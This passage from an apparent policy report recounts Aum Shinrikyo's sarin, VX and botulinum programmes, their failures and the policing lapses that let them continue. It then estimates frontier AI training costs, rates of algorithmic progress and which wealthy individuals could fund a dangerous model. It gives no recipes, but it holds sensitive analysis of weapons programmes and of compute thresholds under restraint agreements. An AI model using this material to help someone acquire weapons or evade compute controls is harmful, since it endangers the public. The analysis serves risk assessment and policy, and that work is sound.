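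By August 1993 Asahara was losing interest in germs. According to Bleek, he came to suspect that American officials had exaggerated their danger to make groups like his waste their time. But Endo kept lobbying for his programme, and the cult used botulinum in at least two more failed attempts on individual enemies. On 15 March 1995 it also left three briefcases of the material in a Tokyo subway station, but that attack failed too.

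### The nerve agents

In June 1993 Murai returned from a trip to Russia and told Tsuchiya that enemies might attack the cult with chemical weapons. He asked Tsuchiya to work out how to identify the weapons, and then to make a sample for comparison. Tsuchiya says he thought the purpose was defensive. About a month later he had made a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, and Murai then asked him for 70 tonnes.

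Tsuchiya was a laboratory researcher and says he was reluctant. The leaders decided to build a factory, Satyan 7, at their base near Mount Fuji. About 100 members worked on it around the clock, and the leaders declared it complete in September 1993. Asahara wanted it to produce two tonnes of sarin a day. Prosecutors later said he planned to spray the sarin from a helicopter.

Satyan 7, the cult's sarin factory, never made sarin. The Senate staff reported in 1995 that it had produced 30 kilograms, and many later accounts say it worked, but further interviews convinced Danzig and colleagues that every batch came from a laboratory. The factory completed only the early stages of the process. The builders had rushed the welding, corrosive liquid leaked from the pipes, and a large spill in July 1994 spread outside the building. Joyu tried to hire a Russian chemical engineer with experience making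 sarin, but failed. The cult shut the plant down that December.

Meanwhile the cult's laboratory kept working, and in late 1993 members used what it made in two attempts to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the head of a much larger Buddhist movement. Murai designed a special truck for the second attempt. Takizawa, who had to build it, warned him that it would catch fire, but Murai told him to build it anyway. The truck caught fire during the attack. The driver, Tomomitsu Niimi, was badly poisoned and survived only because others gave him an antidote.

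The cult built a better truck, and on the night of 27 June 1994 its members drove it to Matsumoto, a city about 100 miles west of Tokyo, to kill three judges due to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. The judges survived, but the breeze carried most of the gas into neighbouring homes and other people died. The court postponed its decision, as Asahara had wanted.

Tsuchiya also made VX, another nerve agent, which the cult used against people it considered enemies. One of these attacks killed a man named Hamaguchi, whom the cult took for a police informer, in December 1994. Bleek writes that the assassination attempts always failed, but the Senate staff and the chronology in Danzig's study both record this death.

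On 1 January 1995 the Japanese press reported that investigators had found chemical traces of sarin near the cult's base. The leaders again expected a raid. Nakagawa went three days without sleep destroying chemicals, including about 20 litres of finished sarin, while Murai disguised the factory by placing a statue of the Buddha at the entrance. In March they learned that the police were about to search the compound. On 18 March they decided to attack the subway lines that run past police headquarters. That left less than two days to make more sarin, and the new batch was about half as strong as the one they had used in Matsumoto. On the morning of 20 March five members carried 11 bags of it onto the trains and managed to open eight.

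Published victim counts differ a good deal. Japan's Ministry of Justice takes its figure for the injured in Matsumoto from criminal trial records. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* gives a number more than three times as high.

| Source | Matsumoto, 1994 | Tokyo subway, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate subcommittee staff | 7 dead, over 500 injured | 12 dead, 5,500 injured |
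| Japan's Ministry of Justice | 8 dead, about 140 injured | |
| Danzig and colleagues | 8 dead, 200 injured | 13 dead, 6,252 injured |
| US State Department | 7 dead, about 500 injured | 13 dead, up to 6,000 sought treatment |

The death counts probably differ because the Senate staff wrote in 1995, when several of the Matsumoto victims were still in comas. A later death would account for the eighth. The injured are harder to count because "injured" covers very different cases. Prosecutors first counted 11 dead and 3,796 injured in Tokyo, and the higher injury count mostly reflects people who later claimed compensation. Danzig and colleagues think that only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm, but some of those had trouble with memory and movement for at least seven years.

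### Why the chemist did better than the biologist

Danzig gave the simplest explanation at the launch of his study. He said a person needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This feel is usually called tacit knowledge. People acquire it through practice and by working beside someone who already has it, and they cannot fully write it down. Danzig and colleagues compare it to playing a sport or speaking a foreign language, which a book can only partly teach.

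Their best example comes from Sou-ichi Makino, a professor who studied anthrax at Endo's old university. They asked him about a laboratory method Endo might have used on his vaccine strain, and he thought Endo would probably have failed. One of Makino's collaborators, already a skilled scientist, had needed six months at the Pasteur Institute in France to learn the method. Endo had no one to teach him and could hardly have asked for help.

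Other biological weapons programmes have had the same problem. Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that such programmes rarely achieve the results their backers expect, however much they spend. An earlier article by Ouagrham-Gormley with the same main title attributes much of this to how an organisation divides up its work, manages its projects and passes on what its members know. Problems in these areas held back Aum and South Africa's small state programme, as well as much larger programmes. Secrecy makes them worse because people who are hiding their work can't freely share what they learn. A review of the book, *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016), welcomes it as a correction to the popular idea that governments and terrorists can easily make such weapons.

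This explanation is persuasive, but Aum is a weak test of it because the comparison is between one good chemist and one biologist working outside his field. If Tsuchiya had been mediocre and Endo an expert in bacteria, the results might have been closer. Danzig and colleagues accept that the difference in ability mattered, but think chemistry would have been easier for most groups. Chemistry also required tacit knowledge, which Aum's leaders discovered only when they tried to produce sarin by the tonne. Tsuchiya could make it in a laboratory after a few weeks, but 100 people with $30 million of buildings and equipment could not make it on an industrial scale. Nakagawa blamed Murai and Takizawa, who had never managed a project of that size and tried to copy the laboratory process directly.

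Chemists can also check within about an hour whether a batch has succeeded, but Endo's colleagues had no such test. Nakagawa bought between 2,000 and 3,000 mice and gave them the botulinum product. It seemed to have no effect, but some of the mice died anyway, leaving him unsure whether it worked. When the attacks failed, some members blamed the bacteria, others blamed the wind, and Endo said the sprayers had killed his anthrax. Nobody in the cult could prove him wrong, and his programme carried on.

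Endo's rank also protected him. Asahara gave out titles for religious progress, and Endo had earned his largely through hard spiritual training and raising money. He suggested that new members should pay thousands of dollars to drink Asahara's blood. Tsuchiya had the more useful skill but was a quiet junior with almost no authority. For the sarin work, Murai assigned him trusted insiders as helpers: Nakagawa, Nakagawa's girlfriend, Murai's own wife and a bodyguard. Tsuchiya felt unable to refuse them because they outranked him. In April 1994 he complained that the cult was using an inferior method that Nakagawa had devised, and Murai scolded him severely. Tsuchiya also had orders at the time to make LSD, mescaline, explosives and several other drugs and poisons.

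Choosing staff this way did keep the secret. In five years no senior member told the police about the weapons, although one of the Sakamoto killers ran off with $1.5 million and bargained for part of it in return for his silence. Danzig and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a terrorist group has to keep such a secret for days to build a conventional bomb, weeks for a chemical weapon, months for a biological one and years for a nuclear one. But an organisation that will only use people it already trusts is limited to the skills they have. Instead of advertising for a bacteriologist, as a company would, Aum gave the job to a virologist because he had the closest expertise among its senior believers.

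Nakagawa said that everything the cult did depended on Asahara's mood. Asahara and his scientists loved science fiction, and some of his plans came from television cartoons. At a meeting in early 1993 he told the scientists to read more science fiction and turn what they imagined into weapons. They looked into giant lasers and plasma guns, and some members travelled to Belgrade to search the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla for a machine that could cause earthquakes. In October 1992 Asahara took about 40 followers to Zaire on what he called a medical mission, apparently hoping to bring back the Ebola virus. His impatience damaged even the more practical projects. When a European company quoted two months to deliver a sprayer, he ordered his followers to build one themselves, and theirs kept breaking.

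The nuclear plan went no further than prospecting. In 1993 the cult acquired a remote 500,000-acre sheep station in Western Australia, where it hoped to mine uranium. Asahara flew to Perth that September with 24 followers, who carried gas masks, a ditch digger and a bottle of acid labelled "hand soap". An Australian court fined Endo and Nakagawa for taking dangerous goods onto an aircraft. The group stayed for eight days. The authorities refused visas for a second trip, and the cult sold the station a year later. Police came to believe that the visitors had also tested sarin on sheep, because they found 29 carcasses and a chemical that sarin leaves behind when it breaks down. Nakagawa called this an internet rumour, and a chemist consulted by Danzig's team found the evidence unconvincing.

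Fear of the police caused most of the long interruptions. The cult abandoned its Namino workshop in 1990 because it misread an arrest over land. It moved the anthrax work out of Tokyo in 1993 after complaints about the smell, and in January 1995 it destroyed its stock of sarin because of a newspaper story. Asahara still wanted the weapons after each scare, but each time the cult lost months of work or material that it could not quickly replace. Danzig said at the launch that paranoia was "an important disruptive factor" in programmes like this.

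### Bungling or persistence?

Everyone agrees that the biological programme failed, but not on what the failure implies for the next group that tries. Bleek calls the failure "over determined", meaning that any one of several mistakes would have been enough to cause it. He thinks Endo most likely never had a dangerous microbe, and would probably have struggled to grow one if he had. Even if Endo had grown one, the cult's members would almost certainly have infected themselves, and their crude equipment would have made few other people ill. On this account, one lucky break would not have given Aum a working weapon.

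That argument is strong for Endo, but as Bleek himself points out, it applies less to biological weapons in general, because many of the mistakes were specific to Aum. A group with a trained bacteriologist, a patient leader and a working sprayer would not have repeated all of them. Bleek concludes that the case gives reason for both comfort and concern.

Danzig and colleagues put more weight on what the cult did after each failure. It switched from one germ to another, then from germs to chemicals. When one of its trucks caught fire, it replaced it with another, which it used to kill eight people. It kept going even after accidents poisoned its own members. Nakagawa believed that the cult would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. Danzig and colleagues describe this as slow trial and error, through which a group without practical skill acquires some. Danzig likens such groups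 to a game of Russian roulette in which most of the chambers are empty, and he and his colleagues expect other determined groups to succeed by the same trial and error.

Aum's persistence helped it mostly in chemistry. In biology, it tried for five years and finished about where it had started, because its members never learned which part of the work was going wrong and so could not improve with practice. Nakagawa's forecast also deserves some caution, since Tsuchiya said that Nakagawa did not understand chemistry. Nobody knows how many people a better batch would have killed. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate subcommittee's staff that the subway attack could easily have killed tens of thousands with better sarin and a better method of release, while Danzig and colleagues say only that it would have been much deadlier. Aum never released any chemical weapon in quite the way it had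 planned, so the larger estimate depends on a competence that the cult did not show.

The attack frightened American officials and scholars. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) says several of them predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. None came in that time, which counts against the most alarming reading of Aum, though it may only mean that few groups have tried so hard. Some specialists doubt that anyone knows the facts well enough to settle the matter. John Parachini, whom Danzig and colleagues quote, wrote in 2005 that accounts of the biological programme relied heavily on news reports and court testimony. Milton Leitenberg, an expert on biological weapons, complained in 2000 that nobody in the US government seemed suited to give the public a better assessment. The prison interviews have since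 filled some of the gaps, but Endo's silence leaves the most important technical questions open.

### Why the police came so late

Aum could persist only because nobody stopped it. The cult killed its first dissenter more than six years before the subway attack, and its members left a great deal of evidence in the years between.

In the Sakamoto family's flat, relatives found a wallet full of money and an Aum badge on the floor. The police took 16 days to visit the cult, and by then Asahara had gone to Germany with several of the killers. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators focused on a local man who had chemicals at home. They thought he had accidentally released the gas while mixing weedkiller, although nothing he owned could have produced it. Two weeks later, a powerful smell spread from the cult's base near Mount Fuji. The police went to the gate but left when members refused to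 let them in. According to the Senate subcommittee's staff, an outside analyst, Kyle Olson, worked out more than the authorities did. In January 1995 he argued that Matsumoto had been a terrorist rehearsal and that the next attack would be in the Tokyo subway.

Part of the reason was legal. Tokyo's government had recognised Aum as a religious corporation in 1989. It had first refused, but gave in after members confronted officials, held demonstrations and threatened to sue the governor. Recognition brought tax advantages and protection from state interference, and Japanese police were generally cautious about investigating religions. Japan also had no law against making poison gas, so even when investigators found traces of sarin beside the compound, they could prosecute only for a specific murder, assault or kidnapping.

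The police forces were divided among themselves, and terrorism was not a priority for them in the early 1990s. Danzig and colleagues describe their pursuit of the cult as remarkably lax. Meanwhile, the cult had recruited at least two serving police officers and some members of the armed forces. When a fingerprint finally connected an Aum member to the kidnapping of a Tokyo notary, the police planned a large search of the cult's buildings. According to the Senate staff, members in the armed forces warned the cult's leaders, who attacked the subway to disrupt the investigation and gain time. Danzig and colleagues think that Asahara also wanted a catastrophe to fulfil his prophecy.

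Japanese experts told the Senate staff that years of impunity had made the cult's leaders feel invincible. Bleek argues that a firm response to a group's early and smaller crimes may prevent larger ones, and Aum's case supports this. Detectives could have investigated the concealed death, the strangling and the Sakamoto murders as ordinary crimes, without knowing anything about sarin or anthrax. An arrest for any of them might have removed Asahara or Murai before Tsuchiya became a monk.

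The police searched Aum's buildings on 22 March 1995, two days after the subway attack. By early September they had carried out more than 500 raids and arrested 398 members, including nearly all the leaders. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* estimates that 80 to 90% of members left. Members who were still free tried several times that spring and summer to release cyanide gas in station toilets, and in May one of their letter bombs blew the fingers off the hand of an official working for Tokyo's governor.

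## What does a frontier training effort cost, and how fast is the cost falling?

Frontier AI costs far more than Aum's most expensive weapons project, a $30 million sarin factory. The computing for one large training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies that do such runs spend billions a year on related work. But once somebody has built a model, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A would-be builder who can't afford to build a frontier model now may be able to afford to match today's models in a few years.

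### The price of one run

Two lines of arithmetic give the computing cost of a training run:

- chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations per second the maker claims for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed used to train the model, which is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

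An H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so at 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost about $700 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. On 100,000 chips, the run would last about 145 days.

| Run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
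| Largest new run that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow | 10²⁴ | 0.7 million | $1.4 million | 7 hours |
| A run about the size of DeepSeek-V3's | 3 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | 21 hours |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $28 million | 6 days |
| A very large run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million | 145 days |
| A run that Belfield thought possible by 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 140 billion | $280 billion | 158 years |

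The GPT-4 figure and the 2030 projection come from Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield imagined the 2030 run using tens of millions of H100s, or the equivalent in newer chips, and nobody would attempt it on 100,000 H100s.

The 5 × 10²⁶ figure is an assumption, not a measurement of any current model. According to the AI Index from Stanford's HAI research institute (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights, the amount of data or the training time for several of their largest systems. Outsiders can still estimate the computing used, but with less information. They also can't safely assume that each new model took more computing than the last. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used to increase its training computing about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but not with GPT-5.

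The cost also depends heavily on utilisation and rental price. At the usual utilisation of 15 to 35% and the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run could cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs, is even less efficient because the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. Denain and Wu assume that this stage gets 20% of the rated speed at best. As developers move more of their computing into reinforcement learning, a given number of FLOP will cost more.

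### Checking the arithmetic on DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful test because the company published the size of the training run and its cost. The model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to correct the weights. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

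At 40% utilisation, that would take 2.3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek (2024) reported 2.788 million, using 2,048 H800 chips for just under two months. The H800 has the same rated speed as the H100 but slower connections between chips. Utilisation of about 33% would explain the difference. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million.

Some people doubted the low figure. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tested it with general rules for how training costs grow with model size, and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours. The two checks show that a run of the reported size would cost about what DeepSeek said it did, but they don't prove that the company told the truth, because they rely partly on its own disclosures. Anyone can count the published weights, but outsiders have to trust DeepSeek's figure of 14.8 trillion training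 tokens.

DeepSeek's model did cost less to train than other companies' models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million H100 hours to train. At $2 an hour, that training would cost $62 million, eleven times as much as DeepSeek's. Much of the difference comes from Llama's design, which uses all 405 billion weights on every token.

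At the end of 2024, a few million dollars' worth of computing was enough to train a model close to the frontier, but developing one cost more. DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.576 million leaves out all earlier research and all experiments on the model's design, methods and data, according to its report. The company's chief executive has said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips to China.

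### What the final run leaves out

DeepSeek's training went unusually smoothly. Sometimes a model's errors suddenly jump, and the developers have to return to an earlier saved copy and repeat the work. DeepSeek reported that it never had to do this. A less experienced team should expect to repeat some work, and if it throws away one complete run, its computing bill for training doubles.

Experiments add much more to the cost than final training runs do. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only about $500 million of that went on the final runs of released models.

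MiniMax and Z.ai, the two smaller Chinese companies, give a better idea of what it costs to follow the leaders. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Even MiniMax's figure, which excludes salaries, is nearly five times what Aum's factory was worth. MiniMax may have saved money by learning from a rival's work. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models.

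Final training runs took roughly 10 to 23% of research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the share was the same at DeepSeek, its $5.6 million run would imply a research budget of $25 million to $58 million. A $700 million run would imply $3 billion to $7 billion. The method is crude because each company released several models in the period and could spread its experiments across them. A would-be builder who wanted only one model might run fewer experiments, but would also start out knowing less about what works.

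The $2 rental price already covers buildings and electricity, since the owner of a rented chip has to recover those costs. A builder who has to hide the work, or doesn't trust a cloud company to keep quiet, would need to buy chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. At that price, 2,048 chips cost $64 million, more than eleven times what DeepSeek-V3's training would have cost in rent. A hundred thousand cost $3.1 billion, against $700 million to rent them for the run. The buyer can reuse or sell the chips, but needs all the money at the start. The newest data centres are larger still, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

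Staff are another cost. The clearest recent accounts come from Anthropic, which filed to go public in 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for computing. The other $5.3 billion covered salaries, marketing and everything else. Epoch AI, which breaks down spending at several AI companies, could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs, so the share spent on researchers is unknown.

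Anthropic's computing bill has grown quickly since then. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports a bill of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing does not separate these three uses, so spending on training alone could be much lower.

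| Company and period | Computing bill | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Research and development | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Research and development | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | Research and development | Denain and Wu |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $7.33 billion | All uses, including serving customers | Reuters |
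| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | All uses | Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | All uses | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2026 (commitment) | About $50 billion | All uses | Epoch AI |

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, less than a twentieth of its bill for a single quarter of 2026. Belfield expected growth like this, writing in 2024 that frontier runs would soon cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, and that no academic group, open-source group or start-up could raise the sums needed by 2030. He was probably too pessimistic about start-ups. Anthropic is about five years old, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) treats Anthropic's building plans as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier computing. But the company also took in $16.3 billion from customers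 in the first half of 2026, and a group that builds in secret can't sell its product.

The costs in the table are for reaching new levels of capability and serving millions of customers. A would-be builder who wants one dangerous system doesn't necessarily have to keep up with that spending, because the system only has to reach the level at which AI becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training that would take, so nobody can put a price on it.

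### Why the same model gets cheaper

Training a program to correctly label 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this example to separate two causes of falling costs: chips do more operations per dollar, and better methods need fewer operations to reach the same result.

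Performance, *p*, can be modeled as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money invested. The function *f*ₕ converts money into operations and depends on the price of hardware. The function *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and depends on the quality of the methods. As hardware gets cheaper and methods improve, the same money buys more performance each year and the same performance costs less.

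The two trends account for most of the fall in cost in the ImageNet example. Pilz and colleagues report that the operations per dollar of chips used for AI doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or 4-fold over four years. Better methods halved the computing needed for ImageNet every nine months, or about 40-fold over the same four years. Together they would cut the cost about 160-fold, and the actual fall was at least 200-fold.

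Language models have followed a similar path. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The same number of FLOP would cost about $28 million at the H100 prices used above, not counting any improvement in methods. Each earlier model became cheaper to match, but the frontier became more expensive because the leaders kept spending more.

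### How fast do methods improve?

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the computing needed for a given capability. If a new method achieves with 10²³ FLOP what used to take 10²⁴, it has saved a factor of ten. Barnett gives a range of 3× to 60× a year, taken from three analyses: one by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, one by Ho in 2026 and one by Aaron Scher in 2025. The range is wide enough to change the whole assessment of would-be builders:

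| Improvement in methods per year | Time for a hundredfold fall in the FLOP needed | Time for a hundredfold fall in cost, if chips also double in value every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16× | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60× | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

Suppose, for illustration, that a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP this year produced the first dangerous AI. Its computing would cost about $700 million. Better methods alone would cut that to about $4 million, the cost of a DeepSeek-V3-sized run, in 4.7 years at 3× a year or in 15 months at 60×. A government would have several years to find and supervise the few organisations able to pay in the slower case, but hardly enough time to pass a law in the faster one.

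Researchers disagree about the rate because nobody can observe it directly. Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models from different years and estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is about 2.5× a year, close to the bottom of Barnett's range. But newer models were usually bigger as well as better designed, and it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. In a 2025 critique, Whitfill argued that correcting for this might cut the total by a factor of about ten, which over eleven years would lower the annual rate only from about 2.5× to 2×.

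The answer also depends on what is held constant. One measure is how much computing it takes to predict the next word equally well, and another is how much it takes to pass the same exam or write the same program. Pilz and colleagues call the first "performance" and the second "capability", and point out that capability can improve abruptly while performance improves smoothly. Measures of capability may also include gains from better data and post-training, which would make progress look faster. Capability is more relevant here because a would-be builder would benefit from any of these savings. But it is harder to measure reliably, because developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it much more capable at anything else.

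These rates may not continue. At 60× a year, the compute needed for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP within four years, which a single H100 could do in about a day. It is very doubtful that anyone could train a frontier model with so little compute. Barnett worries, more modestly, that if progress continues unabated, a single consumer graphics chip might at some point, which he does not specify, be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and governments could then no longer control AI by controlling chips.

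### Savings that need a large budget

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important improvements in method save a much larger proportion in large runs than in small ones. The calculations so far use the same proportion for everyone.

They began with a small modern Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer parts cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an earlier kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. All the changes together cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have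 given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and multiplying published savings will overstate the total.

Gundlach and colleagues then used other research to estimate the gains from methods their experiments had missed. Even with those gains included, small training runs became less than 100 times more efficient, whereas Ho and colleagues had found a 22,000-fold gain over the same period. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5× a year.

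To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the amount of computing. When they extended these trends to the much larger runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. A factor of 352 came from the move to Transformers. Another factor of 3.7 came from a better way of dividing the computing between a bigger model and more training data, called Chinchilla scaling after the model that demonstrated it. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the gain.

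They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than small ones. This is reassuring about a hobbyist, but much less so about a billionaire or a well-funded group. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, and the curves begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an H100 at 40% utilisation performs in 25 seconds. Somebody who can spend $4 million on a run can work at a far larger scale, where Transformers and Chinchilla scaling bring large gains.

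The long extrapolation is also a weakness of the paper. The researchers measured the difference between LSTMs and Transformers in tiny models and assumed it kept growing at the same rate over many orders of magnitude. They studied only pre-training methods from before 2024, so their results don't cover the reinforcement learning that developers have since used to improve reasoning.

Scale also complicates the use of any single annual rate. If a method helps more in larger training runs, progress will look faster whenever companies scale up, even if nobody invents anything. Computing budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth may explain most of the measured progress. If so, the rate should drop when budgets stop growing. That is one reason to expect slower progress under a restraint agreement, apart from the agreement's ban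 on research.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* draws the opposite lesson from DeepSeek-V3, arguing that better methods could keep raising capabilities even if the supply of computing suddenly stopped growing. The two views are partly compatible. DeepSeek's main saving came from using only some of the model's weights at a time, a technique that Gundlach and colleagues credit with a twofold saving. DeepSeek had less computing than its American rivals, but it still had thousands of advanced chips and the staff to test its ideas on them.

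Having less computing power can make a company more efficient, because it can't outspend its rivals and has to try riskier ideas. But Epoch AI points out that testing those ideas at full scale also takes a lot of computing power. The cheapest course for an outsider is to let the leading companies do the testing and copy what works, but this has become harder. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023, and Pilz and colleagues think that frontier companies' methods now spread mainly when employees change jobs.

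### More builders at the old level, leaders at a new one

Falling costs have two effects in Pilz and colleagues' model. The access effect is that more people can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better AI system. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with three developers: a large company at the frontier, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can build a system with some new capability. As costs fall, the large company can build one, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By then, the large company has a better system.

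If they are right, dangerous capabilities should usually appear first at the companies with the most computing power. Before others caught up, those companies and their governments would have some time to test the model, warn people and use it to build defences, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws that a weaker model might later exploit. How long they would have depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and at 60× a year it might be months.

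Whether the leaders' advantage protects anyone depends on the kind of danger. In computer security, an attacker with last year's model may do little damage against defenders with this year's, because the outcome depends on the gap between them. Pathogen design could work differently. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somewhat weaker AI had helped to create. A group with AI capable of helping to create such an agent would be dangerous however far ahead the leaders were. The same applies to a group that builds an AI nobody can control, unless the leaders have already built a stronger one that they can control.

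For the worst outcomes, the absolute level of capability a developer reaches seems to matter more than its gap with the leaders, so the access effect is the more worrying of the two. The leaders' growing budgets don't make it more expensive to reach a level they have already passed. They may even make it cheaper, because a latecomer knows that the level can be reached and roughly how others reached it.

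Some dangerous abilities may never have needed a frontier budget. Pilz and colleagues think most will appear first in large general-purpose models, but mention specialised biological models as an exception. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3. At $2 an hour, that much computing now costs about $140. That sum would not cover the data or expertise AlphaFold required, and AlphaFold is not itself a weapon. But the price of computing would not stop anyone from attempting a harmful model of that size.

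The model also assumes that the leading developers keep improving their AI. Under a restraint agreement the law-abiding ones would stop, so a would-be builder who kept improving would get closer to them each year. If the forbidden level lay above anything that existed when the agreement began, no lawful developer would reach it first, so defenders would not have the capability before the would-be builder did. The 10²⁴ FLOP cap in Scher and colleagues' draft limits what a builder can do only if that much computing is too little to make something dangerous, and every improvement in methods makes this less likely.

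## Could a billionaire pay for it?

A training run that broke the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would cost about $1.4 million in rented computing, so any billionaire could afford one if someone would rent them the chips. Getting near the frontier costs hundreds of times more. Most rich people who have spent that much on AI have used other people's money as well as their own.

### What four budgets buy

The estimates below again assume $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. Voltage Park, an American cloud company, advertises H100s from $1.99 an hour, so $2 is realistic for a small order. The third column assumes that the final run takes 15% of the budget, a share within the range at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and that experiments and failures take the rest. The estimates exclude salaries.

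| Budget | H100s it rents for a year | Size of the final run | People who could pay with their whole fortune | People who could pay with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 570 | 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of DeepSeek-V3's | All 3,428 billionaires and many others | All 3,428 and many others |
| $100 million | 5,700 | 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's | All 3,428 and some others | All 3,428 |
| $1 billion | 57,000 | 10²⁶ FLOP, five times GPT-4's | All 3,428 | 112 to 401 |
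| $10 billion | 570,000 | 10²⁷ FLOP, fifty times GPT-4's | 112 to 401 | 20 |

The numbers of people come from Forbes's March 2026 list. Exame's *Bilionários do mundo acumulam US$ 20,1 tri* (2026) gives the total and the number worth more than $100 billion, which is 20. WSFL's *Forbes 2026 World's Billionaires List is here. Some rankings may surprise you* (2026) puts the 112th fortune at $22.7 billion and the 402nd at $8.8 billion, so between 112 and 401 people had at least $10 billion. The tenth in the last column is a guess at how much of a fortune its owner could turn into cash without ruining the value of the rest.

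A reckless builder could spend the whole budget on one training run. A billion dollars would then buy about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but one serious mistake could waste all of it.

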